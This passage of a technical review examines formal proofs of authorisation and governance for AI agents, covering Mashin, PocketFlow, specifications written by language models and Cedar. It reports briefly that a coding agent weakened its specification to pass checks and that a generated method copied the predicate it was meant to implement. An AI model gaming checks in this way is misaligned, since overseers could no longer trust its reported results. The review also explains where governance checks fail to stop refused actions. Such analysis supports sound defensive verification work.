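The lemmas cover five cases out of infinitely many. A predicate that refused only the four bad cases would pass. A predicate that ignored the order number would also pass, because the scope lemma changes only the amount. A careful author would add a lemma for each value that the scope limits, and for the boundaries, such as a request at exactly 15:00.

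A general lemma covers a whole class of requests. The one below shows that the predicate refuses any request that arrives after every capability in the record has expired:

```lean
theorem rejects_all_expired (record revoked : List Capability) (r : Request)
    (old : ∀ c ∈ record, c.expiry ≤ r.time) : ¬ onRecord record revoked r := by
  rintro ⟨c, hc, _, _, _, _, inTime⟩
  exact absurd inTime (Nat.not_lt.mpr (old c hc))
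```

The proof assumes that some capability `c` covers the request. The condition `inTime` then implies that `c` has not expired, which contradicts `old`. The concrete lemmas are still useful alongside this one because a reader can compare them directly with what Dana said.

The model also assumes that its inputs are authentic. The caller is a number in the request, and no lemma shows that the shop authenticated the agent that sent it. There is also no lemma connecting these definitions to the program that sends the money.

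Surapani and colleagues consider model checking suitable for a separate property, that every tool call passes through the enforcement point. The check would use a simplified, finite model of the agent's work. They are less hopeful about formalising the link between a grant and the person's intention. A program can check that a grant exists and has an end date, but not that it faithfully records what the person wanted.

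*APEX* (2026) proves a theorem of the same form, that the user's task authorises every effect the system commits. One of its stated assumptions, "contract fidelity", makes this gap explicit. The assumption is that the task authorises every effect in the system's contract, which is its list of permitted effects. If Dana's contract permitted payments to any account, this assumption would be false. The proof would still be valid, but the theorem would not protect Dana.

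## The Mashin governance proofs: what the safety predicate leaves out

Mashin is a commercial language and runtime for AI workflows, which combine calls to a language model with steps such as storing data or calling an outside service. In *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures*, McCann (2026) reports 454 theorems about how Mashin controls these steps. Rocq, a proof checker formerly called Coq, checked all of them, and none is "admitted", Rocq's term for left unproved. The central result is that every program run through Mashin's governance operator is safe.

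McCann's *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (2026) builds a more general theory on the same proofs. Both papers date from April 2026, and McCann works for the company that makes Mashin. A later paper about the system, *Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems* (2026), cites the 454 theorems as proof that every action goes through governance and that "no bypass path exists".

"Safe" here means that a program satisfies a predicate called `gov_safe`, so the central theorem guarantees only what this predicate requires. Under the rules in *Effect-Transparent Governance*, a program can ask for permission, be refused, act anyway and still count as safe. Mashin's operator stops such a program, but the safety theorem doesn't prove this.

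### Programs as trees of events

A Mashin program emits directives, which are requests such as "call this service" or "store this value". A handler turns each directive into input or output (I/O), for instance by sending a refund request to a payment service. The governance operator wraps the handler and adds checks that run before the I/O.

McCann represents a program as an interaction tree, which has three kinds of node:

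- **Return:** the program ends with a value.
- **Silent step:** the program continues without doing anything visible.
- **Visible event:** the program does something that has an answer, and the tree has one branch for each possible answer.

In a governed program, the visible events are governance checks and I/O. A check has two branches, "yes" and "no", and a proof about the tree has to cover both. An I/O event has a branch for each result the outside service might return.

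Some programs never stop, so a tree can be infinite. McCann therefore defines `gov_safe` coinductively. A tree satisfies the predicate if no step on any path through it breaks a rule, even if the path never ends.

### A flag that stays true

The predicate uses a flag that records whether the program currently has permission to perform I/O. The flag is false at the start. Written safe(*a*, *t*) for a flag *a* and a tree *t*, the rules are:

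- If *t* returns a value, it is safe.
- If *t* takes a silent step to *t′*, it is safe when safe(*a*, *t′*) holds.
- If *t* makes a governance check, it is safe when safe(true, *k*(*x*)) holds for every answer *x*.
- If *t* performs I/O, it is safe only when *a* is true and safe(true, *k*(*x*)) holds for every result *x*.

Here *k*(*x*) is the branch that follows the answer or result *x*. For I/O, McCann prints this rule in Rocq:

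```coq
(forall x, F true (k x)) -> gov_safeF F true (VisF (inr1 e) k)
```

The `true` to the right of the arrow is the value the flag must have before the I/O event `e`. The `true` to the left is its value afterwards, so the program keeps its permission after using it. McCann explains that the rule for checks applies whatever the flag's value, because "governance events grant permission". A check therefore grants permission even if its answer is "no".

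Consider a program that asks whether it may send a refund and ignores the answer:

```text
check: may this program send the refund?
    yes -> send the refund, then return
    no  -> send the refund, then return
```

The flag starts as false. After the check it is true in both branches, so both may send the refund, and both then return. The program therefore satisfies `gov_safe`.

By the same reasoning, much worse programs also count as safe. Once the flag is true, no rule makes it false again and no rule rejects a tree whose flag is true, so every later tree satisfies the predicate. A program could make one check, be refused, and then send a thousand refunds without another check.

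When the flag is false, the only trees that fail are those whose first visible event is I/O. The theorem that every governed program is safe therefore means only that a governed program doesn't perform I/O before its first check.

This conclusion follows from the rules as McCann prints and describes them. If the Rocq source contains a different rule for checks, the example would have to be tested against it.

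### What the operator adds

McCann proves that a program that performs I/O before any check fails `gov_safe`, and uses this lemma to argue that filters on a model's output can't replace checks on its actions, since a filter may change the content of an unchecked message without stopping it. Under the flag rules above, though, a filter that made one irrelevant check before its first message would pass `gov_safe`.

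Mashin's protection against refused actions comes from the operator. In simplified form, it handles each directive like this:

```text
run the trust, permission, phase and pre-hook checks,
    stopping at the first "no"
if all four answered "yes":
    let the handler carry out the directive
    run the guardrails, log the result and broadcast the event
otherwise:
    loop forever
```

If the permission check refuses a refund, the handler never receives the directive. The program then takes silent steps forever, which McCann calls divergence. McCann explains that the deployed system's runtime detects a denial through a timeout.

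A separate theorem, `interp_directive_denied_no_io`, states that when a model of Mashin's interpreter denies a directive, no I/O occurs. This is much closer to what a customer would want to know, but it concerns one interpreter's decisions and doesn't change which programs satisfy `gov_safe`.

The safety theorem depends little on how the operator responds to a refusal. If a programmer deleted the condition "if all four answered yes" and the final loop, the operator would still run the checks, but it would then let the handler carry out every directive. This altered operator would satisfy the theorem, because each governed program would still begin with a check or have no visible event at all.

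The altered operator also satisfies McCann's other main theorem, semantic transparency. Under this theorem, if every check returns "yes", a governed program gives the same result as the ungoverned one, apart from the governance events. The altered operator behaves exactly like the original in that case, so the theorem holds for both. Transparency does exclude an operator that refuses everything, which would satisfy the safety theorem because looping forever is always safe.

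In *Algebraic Semantics*, McCann turns these results into three axioms for any governance operator: safety, transparency, and a requirement that equivalent handlers remain equivalent after wrapping. The rest of the theory applies to any operator that meets all three. The altered operator with the lasting flag meets them too, although it carries out every refused action.

The safety theorem also holds however the checks produce their answers. It models a check as an event that returns "yes" or "no", so it would still hold if a permission check always returned "yes", much as the ten-line Lean proof worked for any definition of "granted".

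### A stricter definition and a handler that writes twice

In *Algebraic Semantics*, McCann defines `gov_safe` differently. The flag becomes true after "yes" and false after "no". I/O still requires a true flag, but each I/O event sets the flag to false. The program that ignores a refusal therefore fails, because the flag is false when it reaches the refund.

The paper repeats the central theorem with this definition: for any handler and any program, the governed program is safe. As a test, suppose a handler performs two I/O operations for one refund directive, first sending the refund and then writing an entry in the shop's accounts.

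| Step | Flag before the step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All four checks answer "yes" | False | The flag becomes true |
| The handler sends the refund | True | Allowed, and the flag becomes false |
| The handler writes the accounts entry | False | Breaks the I/O rule |

The governed program isn't safe under this definition, so the theorem as printed is false for this handler. It holds for handlers that perform at most one I/O operation per directive, but McCann states it for all handlers. A handler returns a tree of I/O events, and the main Rocq proof explicitly covers several operations under a single set of checks.

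McCann reports that everything compiles, so the most likely explanation is that the Rocq proofs use the lasting flag and *Algebraic Semantics* describes a stricter rule than the one proved. A hidden limit on handlers would also resolve the conflict, but the theorem doesn't state one.

A definition between the two would fit the operator better. Under it, a check would set the flag to its answer, and I/O would leave the flag unchanged. The central theorem would then hold for every handler, because the flag stays true during all the handler's I/O after four "yes" answers, and the operator loops without performing any I/O after a "no". The theorem would not hold for the altered operator that ignores refusals.

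The table applies all three definitions to four small programs:

| Program | Flag stays true | Flag resets after I/O | Flag follows the last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without a check | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Asks, receives "no", acts | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Asks, receives "yes", writes twice | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Permission check answers "no", a later check answers "yes", program acts | Safe | Safe | Safe |

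The last row is a problem for all of them because they use a single flag for every kind of check, so a "yes" from the phase check can cancel a "no" from the permission check. Mashin's operator prevents this by stopping at the first refusal. To require the same behaviour, the predicate would have to record each of the four answers and accept I/O only when all are "yes". The permission should also end with its directive, so that approval for one refund doesn't cover the next.

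*Algebraic Semantics* has another rule for traces, the sequences of checks and I/O events that happen in a run. McCann calls a trace well governed if at least one passing check comes before every I/O event. A refund breaks this rule if the only check before it failed. But a refund that failed the permission check would satisfy the rule if the trust check had passed just before.

The public source could settle which definition Rocq checked. The GitHub page of mashin-live lists a repository called `governance-proofs` with 548 theorems in 32 modules, whereas the papers report 454 theorems and mostly give 36 modules. The repository may therefore differ from the version in the papers. Anyone with the source could try to prove this lemma:

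```coq
~ gov_safe false
    (Vis (inl1 (GovCheck s)) (fun _ => Vis (inr1 e) k))
```

The symbol `~` means "not". The tree makes a check `s`, ignores the answer (`fun _`) and performs the I/O event `e`. If Rocq accepts a proof of this statement, a program that ignores a refusal counts as unsafe. With the lasting flag, no such proof can exist, because the program satisfies the predicate.

### A certificate for every handler

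In *Algebraic Semantics*, McCann introduces a "governed handler", a handler packaged with a proof of safety that is meant to act as a certificate. McCann argues that a handler that performs I/O without governance checks can't have such a proof, and so can't enter the governed part of the system.

The certificate doesn't test the handler by itself, however. It requires a proof that programs are safe after the operator has wrapped the handler:

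certificate(*h*) ⇔ for every program *t*, safe(false, run(*G*(*h*), *t*))

Here *G*(*h*) is the wrapped handler. By the central theorem, the condition on the right holds for every *h*, so every handler can have a certificate. McCann also proves this, as the theorem `Gov_governed`. A handler that ignores the payee in each refund request and always pays an attacker could therefore have a certificate.

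Handlers of this type can produce only I/O events, and the operator adds the governance checks. The certificate therefore describes a property of the operator and doesn't distinguish one handler from another. A useful certificate would have to include something about the handler itself, for example that it performs only the operation named in the directive.

Under the stricter definition, some handlers would have no certificate, including the one that sends a refund and writes to the accounts. `Gov_governed` would then be false, because it is the claim that every handler has a certificate.

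A theorem that connects the interpreter model to `gov_safe` has a related weakness. According to this theorem, if the interpreter allows a directive, the governed version is safe. But the central theorem already establishes that the governed version is safe whether or not the interpreter allows the directive. The statement would still be true if "allows" were replaced with "denies", so it provides no evidence that the interpreter allows the right directives.

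The theorems about Mashin's log include another unused condition. Each log entry contains a hash, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash, which makes later changes detectable. McCann proves that every trace produces a valid log, then proves separately that every well-governed trace does. The second result follows from the first without using the condition that the trace is well-governed.

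An auditor could still use the log to find a faulty operator. If the operator carried out a refused refund, the log in this model would contain the refusal followed by the I/O event. A valid log shows only that nobody changed the record afterwards. McCann's proof assumes a hash function that never gives two inputs the same code, which real hash functions only approximate.

### What a Mashin capability contains

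The permission check depends on a program's trust level and the capabilities it declares. In *Algebraic Semantics*, McCann lists six trust levels, from "untrusted" to "system". Untrusted programs may call only a language model. Programs at the top two levels may perform every kind of operation.

A capability in Mashin is a class of operations, such as using memory or calling another program, rather than an unforgeable token for a particular resource. The model has 14 kinds of directive, including web requests, database operations and calls to MCP tools. Each kind requires a specific capability, except those that only record or broadcast what happened.

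The capability model records very little of Dana's refund grant:

| Part of Dana's grant | In Mashin's capability model |
|---|---|
| Holder: agent A | Absent. A trust level describes a program's standing but doesn't identify a caller |
| Operation: refund | A broad class, such as a call to a tool or a web request |
| Resource: order 1042 | Absent |
| Ceiling: 50 euros | Absent |
| Expiry: 15:00 | Absent, since the check has no clock |
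| Revocation by Dana | Absent, since there is no individual grant to withdraw |

A directive has parameters, which could include a refund's order number and amount, but McCann explains that governance predicates use the directive's kind, trust level and capabilities. If agent A may refund 30 euros on order 1042 at 14:20, agent B may refund 5,000 euros on order 7 at 23:00, provided both run at the same trust level with the same declared capabilities.

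A developer could also enforce Dana's limits elsewhere in the operator. A pre-hook could look up her grant and compare it with the refund, and the operator would stop if the hook returned "no". The proofs treat a hook as just another event with a yes-or-no result, so the comparison would need its own specification and proof. The development also includes a module for changing policies and rolling them back, which might let an operator remove a whole class of operations from a program, but Dana needs to withdraw one refund without disabling the others.

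McCann proves that a program with no capabilities can only emit directives that record or report events, so it can't call a language model, make a web request or start another program. The proofs also show that untrusted code can't make web requests or run shell commands. Within the capability model's limits, these theorems have real content, because they would be false if the capability check accepted everything.

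If one program needs only memory and another only a language model, running them in sequence requires at most those two capabilities. Someone writing a large workflow can therefore calculate an upper limit on the capabilities it needs from the limits of its parts. This limit holds at every trust level, so a workflow built only from memory and language-model steps can't make web requests, even at the "system" level.

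`compositional_closure`, one of the main theorems about policies, is much weaker than its name suggests. McCann defines policies that combine capability and trust checks with "and", "or" and "not", and a function that evaluates them to true or false. The theorem states that each combined policy evaluates to true or false, which holds for every function with a yes-or-no result, including one that always returns true.

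### The random tests and the 188th input

The Rocq proofs describe a model, whereas Mashin runs on the Erlang virtual machine. To connect the two, McCann used Rocq to translate some of the model's functions into OCaml and linked the result into the runtime. The runtime uses these functions to decide whether a trust level permits a capability and whether the interpreter allows a directive. It never evaluates `gov_safe`, so a weakness in that predicate doesn't by itself let a refused action through.

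The link has gaps. An unverified C bridge connects the two languages. If the translated code is unavailable, the runtime falls back on an ordinary Elixir version. McCann compared this version with the translated code for every combination of trust level and capability.

McCann also tested more than 70,000 random sequences of directives, comparing the decisions of the code translated from Rocq, the Elixir interpreter, and a separate Elixir version of the specification. McCann reports no disagreements among the three. The proved code added no measurable delay in 50 timed runs, with a median of 0.23 milliseconds for governed execution and 0.24 for ungoverned.

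An earlier round of tests did find a fault, on the 188th random input, which was a directive to run a shell command. The specification allowed the directive, but the runtime rejected it. The interpreter looked for a capability called `compute.exec`, while the runtime's list contained only `compute.code.execute`. Each part worked correctly by itself, so tests of the separate parts had missed the mismatch. McCann added the missing entry.

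The fault blocked permitted work but didn't let a forbidden action through. It is still good evidence for the method, because random testing found an error that the proofs couldn't reveal. The proofs were about the specification, which was right about this command, and the error was in the running software.

These tests can detect differences between the specification and the runtime, so they miss any condition that both lack. Neither the specification nor the runtime compares the current time with a grant's expiry. If agent A requested its refund at 15:10, both could allow it, and the test would count that as agreement.

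## Containment Verification: tests that a specification rules something out

A single lemma about a program that ignores a refusal would establish what Mashin's safety predicate rules out. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) builds related tests into the process of writing the specification. Its main result is a proof that an agent framework performs only permitted actions, whatever its language model outputs. The tests matter as much as the theorem because language models generated most of the specification and the proof.

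### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

PocketFlow is a very small framework that runs an agent as a graph. Each node does one piece of work and returns a label, and PocketFlow follows the edge with that label to the next node. Moon and Varshney describe this loop in Dafny and declare the language model as a method without a body. In simplified form:

```dafny
method {:extern} GetActionFromLLM(c: Constants, v: Variables)
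  returns (action: Action)
```

The method has no body, so Dafny can use only the type of its result, and the proof must hold for every value of `Action`. The proof therefore covers a model under prompt injection or a hostile model as well as one that behaves well.

The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on a list, and take no more than a set number of steps. If the model requests anything else, the framework produces an event with no outside effect.

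The proof compares two state machines. An abstract machine states what may happen at the boundary between the framework and the outside world, and a concrete one describes PocketFlow's loop. The soundness theorem has two assumptions:

- Every step of the abstract machine obeys the policy, whatever actions arrive.
- Every concrete step matches an abstract step with the same action and a corresponding event, and if the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the concrete one.

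Every concrete step therefore obeys the policy, for any sequence of actions. Formally, Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) holds at every step, where Π is the policy, *s* and *s′* are the states before and after the step, *a* is the model's action and *e* is the resulting event. The proof is by induction. The concrete and abstract machines start in matching states, and each concrete step has a corresponding abstract step that leads to another matching pair of states.

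Moon and Varshney's theorem applies to a running agent only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the modelled interface, an assumption they call effect exclusivity. If a shop's agent could open its own network connection, the theorem wouldn't cover a refund sent that way. Portico and AID-Guard depend on the same condition. Dafny compiles the proved loop into Python, but the proof doesn't cover the Python runtime, the operating system or concurrent actions, so Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox as well.

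The guarantee can only be as specific as the interface. PocketFlow's model has four kinds of action, and its tool rule checks only whether the tool's name is on a list. If a refund tool is on the list, the rule permits a refund of any amount at any time. The theorem also guarantees almost nothing about what shell commands do if the list includes a tool that runs them.

### A specification that restates the code

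The theorem takes the policy as given, so its value depends on who wrote the policy and what they based it on. If a language model omits the expiry check from a refund gate and then writes the specification from its own code, the specification has the same omission and Dafny accepts the proof.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens. They gave three models a written requirement and a faulty C program, without mentioning the fault, and asked for a specification. Across 903 faulty programs, the models' 2,709 attempts produced 1,730 specifications with valid syntax, and 185 of these let the faulty program pass verification. An automatic classification based on test runs classed 111 of the 185 as following the program's error and 74 as too weak to expose it. Most of the other 1,545 failed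 verification, as they should have, but often for the wrong reason. The classification counted the specification as correct in only 676 of the 2,709 attempts.

Weak specifications are also common when the program is right. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 verified specifications of Java methods, most of them written by language models, and found that 22.7% had no postcondition, so they required nothing of the result. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) found that 3,323 of 3,910 specifications for verified Dafny methods allowed more than one result for the same input. One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 therefore passes verification, although the original returns 462 for one test input.

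These are mostly programming exercises, so the percentages don't carry over to authorisation policies. Silva and colleagues cite a closer example from earlier work. IronFleet, a verified distributed system, discards duplicate requests. Researchers disabled this protection with a small patch, and the system still passed verification because its specification never required each request to run only once. A payment service with the same gap could pay a refund twice.

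### The information barrier

Moon and Varshney's main remedy is to hide the code from the model that derives the safety condition. That model receives an interface contract, which describes the types of the framework's nodes, and a template with a fixed set of fields. A later step in the pipeline receives the code and models it, but cannot weaken the condition.

They argue that this excludes restatements of the code by construction:

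MI(*P*; *I* | *R*, *θ*) = 0

Here *P* is the condition, *I* the implementation, *R* the contract and template, and *θ* the model's weights. MI is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing reveals nothing about the other. The equation is correct, but details of the code can still reach the writer through *R*, because the contract comes from an earlier phase in which a model explores the code. The equation also holds the weights fixed, so it ignores whatever the model learned about PocketFlow in training.

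Hiding the code from the person who writes a condition prevents them from copying the program, but they can still write a condition that accepts everything.

Hiding code usually makes verification harder. When Wang and colleagues gave models the requirement and only the first line of a correct program, 139 of 1,500 specifications verified, compared with 277 when the models saw the whole program. Moon and Varshney avoid some of this difficulty because the step that writes the proof can see the implementation. Wang and colleagues also tried a two-stage method in which the model first worked from the requirement alone. On faulty programs, the number of correct specifications rose only from 676 to 680. But their second stage could revise the first stage's conditions, which Moon and Varshney's method doesn't allow.

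### What the three gates test

A specification must pass three gates before Dafny attempts the final proof:

1. **Resolution.** The files must parse and have consistent types, within 30 seconds.
2. **Vacuity.** The pipeline weakens the proof in two ways. It reduces the invariant, the condition that the proof carries from one step to the next, to a bare requirement that the state is well formed. It also empties the bodies of the lemmas. Verification of this weakened version must fail.
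3. **Discrimination.** A language model puts a plausible modelling error into the proof file. Verification of this version must fail too.

The second gate adapts vacuity detection from model checking. The third follows IronSpec, an earlier tool that tests specifications with deliberately faulty versions.

Both gates alter only the proof file and leave the policy, the main theorem and the fixed definitions unchanged, so they test whether the proof needs that file's contents. If the tool rule accepted every tool, the weakened proof could still fail because it also has to show that the step counter agrees with the recorded history. The specification would then pass the gate. When a specification fails a gate, the repair step may edit only the proof file, so it cannot strengthen a weak policy.

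A failed verification is also weak evidence that a specification is demanding, because Dafny may fail only for lack of a hint that the gate has deleted. In one of Silva and colleagues' examples, the specification allowed exactly one result, but Dafny could not confirm this until the proof contained some intermediate steps. In a Java example, Misu and colleagues scored specifications by the fraction of 33 altered versions of a program that failed verification. The empty specification `ensures true`, which cannot detect any alteration, still scored 0.09 because the verifier could not prove a range check in altered code.

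### Four runs and a field that nobody wrote

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times on two workflows to compare it with and without the barrier. One workflow reads files, and the other retrieves documents to answer questions. Every path through the workflows passed all three gates, and Dafny verified each path in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

For the file reader, the template already had the right fields, and the barrier made little difference. The specification written with access to the code contained a few traces of it, such as citations of source lines, but it didn't have the fault the barrier is meant to prevent, which is restating the code.

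The document workflow produced a different fault. Its agent adds each document it reads to a list called `docs_read`, and may read only documents in `allowed_docs`. The template has neither field. It has `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`. Behind the barrier, the model used `tool_calls` to stand for documents, so the rule still required every document to be on a permitted list. The model that could see the code recognised that the fields didn't match and left `tool_calls` alone at every step:

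```dafny
&& v'.tool_calls == v.tool_calls
```

`v` is the state before a step and `v'` is the state after it. The list of recorded tool calls starts empty and stays empty, so the rule that every recorded call is permitted holds no matter which documents the agent reads. A refund policy would have the same fault if it checked every entry in `refunds` but the program recorded payments in `payouts`.

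Both specifications passed all three gates. Moon and Varshney conclude that the gates are necessary but not sufficient, and they propose also checking that each safety rule applies to at least one item in some reachable state. This check would expose the empty list but not a rule that accepts every tool, because the list could then fill up with forbidden calls and satisfy the check.

The four runs show that the pipeline can finish on two small workflows and that its gates can miss an empty rule, but they are too few to estimate how often either happens. The difference between the two document specifications might even be due to chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently. The paper also reports no case in which a gate rejected a bad specification, so the runs provide no evidence that the gates catch errors.

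### Replacing the goal

Mei and Douglas test for contradictory assumptions by replacing a proof's conclusion with an opaque goal and rerunning the proof. The test needs a finished proof, and two of their three outside datasets had none. It therefore played no part in 27 of the 39 alarms that their vacuity checks raised across all three.

They also prepared 20 statements with deliberately impossible assumptions. The vacuity check flagged none of them, probably because nobody had completed proofs for the altered statements. Another of their checks, which has one model translate the Lean statement into English and a second compare the translation with the source, flagged all 20.

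Even with a finished proof, the test misses a contradiction that the proof doesn't use. Suppose someone adds the assumptions "no grant has expired" and "some grant has expired" to `executed_was_granted`. The theorem then applies to no record. Its proof, `h.2`, still proves only that the request was granted, so it fails when the goal is replaced by an opaque one, and the test doesn't flag the contradiction.

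Silva and colleagues use a test that doesn't depend on how the proof works. They add `assert false` at the end of the code they are checking and run Dafny to try to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other, but a failed proof doesn't show that they are consistent, because Dafny can fail to detect a contradiction.

### Programs that ignore their input

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tested 250 Dafny specifications with programs that should not satisfy them. No placeholder program verified, and neither did any program that returned a constant or an empty result, a test that applied to 234 of the specifications. A language model that compared the specifications with the original problems still found 14 that needed correction, and Breen and colleagues revised them before release. One draft represented a set of chosen objects as a list but allowed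 the same object to appear twice.

The same test works well on a refund gate with this contract:

```dafny
method Decide(r: Request) returns (allowed: bool)
  ensures allowed <==> granted(r)
```

A program that always returns true satisfies the contract only if every request is granted, and one that always returns false satisfies it only if none is. Trying to verify both programs therefore tests for both extremes. The contract needs the double arrow because `==>` would forbid wrong payments without requiring correct ones, so the program that always returns false would verify even with a sound predicate.

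Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it permits exactly one result for each valid input, but a strong specification still needs this test. For example, `ensures allowed == true` is strong, yet it requires every refund to be approved.

Breen and colleagues also had to stop their coding agent from making its task easier by changing the specification. A program checks that the original `requires` and `ensures` clauses are still in the file. The agent could pass this check by keeping the clause `allowed <==> granted(r)` and redefining `granted` as true, so a second language model looks for such changes.

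### Two readings of the same text

In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) has two models separately formalise the same entry criteria, such as a minimum age, from 96 clinical trials. One model, the Specifier, writes a predicate called `MatchSpec`. The other, the Implementer, writes a method that must return the same answer, and Dafny checks whether it does.

In a first version, both models received the same list of facts that a program had already extracted. Dafny accepted 50 of 52 methods at the first attempt, but the models had never had an opportunity to disagree. In the revised version, each model reads the original text, and the Implementer sees only the names and types of the predicate's parameters. Agreement fell sharply:

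| Specifier | Implementer | Agreed | Missed criteria | Contradictory limits |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions, because Maji told Specifiers to read literally and Implementers to infer the intention. In the first row, agreement fell from 78.6% for texts with up to three numeric limits to 15.4% for texts with eight or more.

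Some contradictions were small, such as "over 18" versus "18 or over". For Dana's grant, one model might write `time < 900` and the other `time <= 900`. Dafny would reject the method because the two conditions differ at exactly 15:00, and somebody could then ask Dana which she meant.

Maji audits the cases that agree in two ways. The mutation audit replaces the conditions with ones that are always true, always false, slightly shifted or reversed, and Dafny must reject every replacement. This exposed one agreed specification that no patient could meet. The gaming audit searches the method for a call to the Specifier's predicate, and also found one case:

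```dafny
eligible := MatchSpec(age, bmi);
```

This method verifies whatever `MatchSpec` says. The search looks only for the name, so it would miss a less direct copy.

Verification is also less likely to catch an omission by the Specifier than one by the Implementer, because the Specifier determines the method's parameters. If the Specifier misses Dana's deadline, the method has no time parameter, so the Implementer cannot check the deadline even if it detected one, and Dafny may report agreement. If only the Implementer misses the deadline, verification fails. Running the pair again with the roles reversed should expose an omission by either model alone, but not one they share. Maji has no human reference answers, so some of the agreement may consist of shared errors.

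### Which faults each check would catch

The checks miss different faults in an authorisation condition. The table assumes that the two-way contract is used for constant programs and the two audits for independent readings.

| Fault in the refund model | Three gates | Opaque goal | Constant programs | Independent readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request counts as granted | Can miss | Misses | Catch | Catch |
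| Anyone can invent the capability | Can miss | Misses | Catch if Dafny finds the invented capability | Not tested, numeric limits only |
| Assumptions contradict each other | Catch only if the whole weakened proof verifies | Catches if the proof uses the contradiction | Catch if Dafny notices it | Not tested |
| No request counts as granted | Can miss | Usually misses | Catch | Catch |
| Expiry is missing | Miss | Misses | Miss | Catch if only the Implementer omits it |

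Constant programs cover the most rows with the least work because they don't need a finished proof or a second model. Neither they nor vacuity detection in model checking can find a missing expiry condition.

Finding that omission requires a test that mentions time. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) adds negative tests to Dafny programs. A negative test is a claim that Dafny should be unable to prove. In some attempts, Dafny accepted the method and only the tests revealed a weak or missing postcondition. For Dana's grant, a negative test would claim that agent A's refund at 15:10 is authorised, and a successful proof would reveal the missing deadline. A rejection lemma is stricter because Dafny has to prove that the refund is not authorised, rather than just fail to prove that it is.

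## Cedar and LeanGuard: proofs about the engine and proofs about the rules

A rejection lemma tests a single grant predicate. Companies with many agents and tools often write their permissions as separate rules and use one general engine to evaluate them. Proofs about the engine can be correct and demanding without showing that any particular rule refuses any request.

Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for authorisation rules, and there are machine-checked proofs about its engine. LeanGuard, a research prototype from 2026, runs rules written in Lean, so rule authors can prove theorems about the same rules LeanGuard uses to make decisions.

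### How Cedar decides a request

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language in which each rule either permits or forbids a request. A rule can name a principal, an action and a resource, and add conditions. In Cedar, "principal" means whoever makes the request, so in the refund example it is agent A rather than Dana.

For each decision, the application gives the engine the rules, the request and data about the users and resources involved. The engine allows a request if at least one permit rule applies to it and no forbid rule does:

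allowed(*P*, *x*) ⇔ (∃ *p* ∈ permits(*P*): *p*(*x*)) ∧ ¬(∃ *f* ∈ forbids(*P*): *f*(*x*))

Here *P* is the set of rules, and *x* is the request together with the data. If *P* is empty, the engine refuses every request, and one forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, one rule of a to-do application lets every user create lists, and another forbids interns from creating them. Both rules apply when an intern tries to create a list, so the engine refuses the request.

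Cedar rules cannot loop, change data or contact another service, so the same inputs always give the same decision. To save time, the engine evaluates only the rules that could apply to the request's principal and resource, a step called slicing.

### Seven theorems and an unconditional permit rule

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, model Cedar in Lean and prove seven properties of the model. The properties hold for every set of rules, including a set that contains only this one:

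```cedar
permit (principal, action, resource);
```

The rule names nobody and has no conditions, so it lets every caller do everything. None of the seven theorems excludes it:

| Property proved in Lean | Why it holds for this rule |
|---|---|
| If a forbid rule applies, the engine refuses | There is no forbid rule |
| If no permit rule applies, the engine refuses | The permit rule always applies |
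| If the engine allows a request, some permit rule applied | This one did |
| The order of the rules and any duplicates make no difference | There is only one rule |
| Slicing doesn't change the decision | The rule names no principal or resource, so slicing always keeps it |
| A rule that passes validation never causes a type error | The rule has no condition to evaluate |
| Every function in the model terminates | This doesn't depend on the rules |

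The theorems still constrain the engine. An engine that ignored forbid rules would violate the first property, and one that allowed requests by default would violate the second. No theorem requires the shop to forbid refunds above 50 euros, but if it added a rule that did, the first theorem would guarantee that the new rule overrides the unconditional permit.

### From the Lean model to the Rust code

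Applications run a Rust version of Cedar that has about 15,700 lines, compared with 1,700 in the Lean model. Amazon's engineers test whether the two agree, but don't prove it. They generate millions of random combinations of rules, data and requests, run both versions on them and investigate any difference. In 2024, they ran each test for six hours a day.

These comparisons, together with random tests of the Rust code alone, had found 21 bugs by the time of the paper. Work on the proofs found four more in the validator, the program that checks rules for type errors before use. One of these made the validator run forever, but only on inputs so unlikely that the random tests had missed it. The tests also missed a fault in the Rust version of `in`, the operation that checks whether a user belongs to a group.

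Trivial conditions also weakened the tests. In a typical run of one test generator, 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false" and tested little of the code. Disselkoen and colleagues added another generator that reduced this share to 9.7%.

### Dana's grant as a Cedar rule

Dana's permission could look like this in Cedar, with the time in minutes after midnight:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"A",
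  action == Action::"refund",
  resource == Order::"1042"
)
when {
  context.amount > 0 && context.amount <= 50 &&
  context.time < 900 &&
  Grant::"dana-1".active
};
```

The first part covers identity, the operation and the order, and the conditions cover the amount, expiry and revocation. The application must authenticate agent A and supply the time from its own clock, while the amount comes from the agent's call.

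The application also has to supply the revocation state, because a Cedar rule cannot look anything up. Here the application keeps a record called `dana-1` and sets `active` to false when Dana withdraws her permission. It must give the engine the current record with every request. The shop could instead delete the rule, but then every copy of the engine would have to receive the new rules. Neither method stops a refund that the engine has approved but the payment service has not yet committed.

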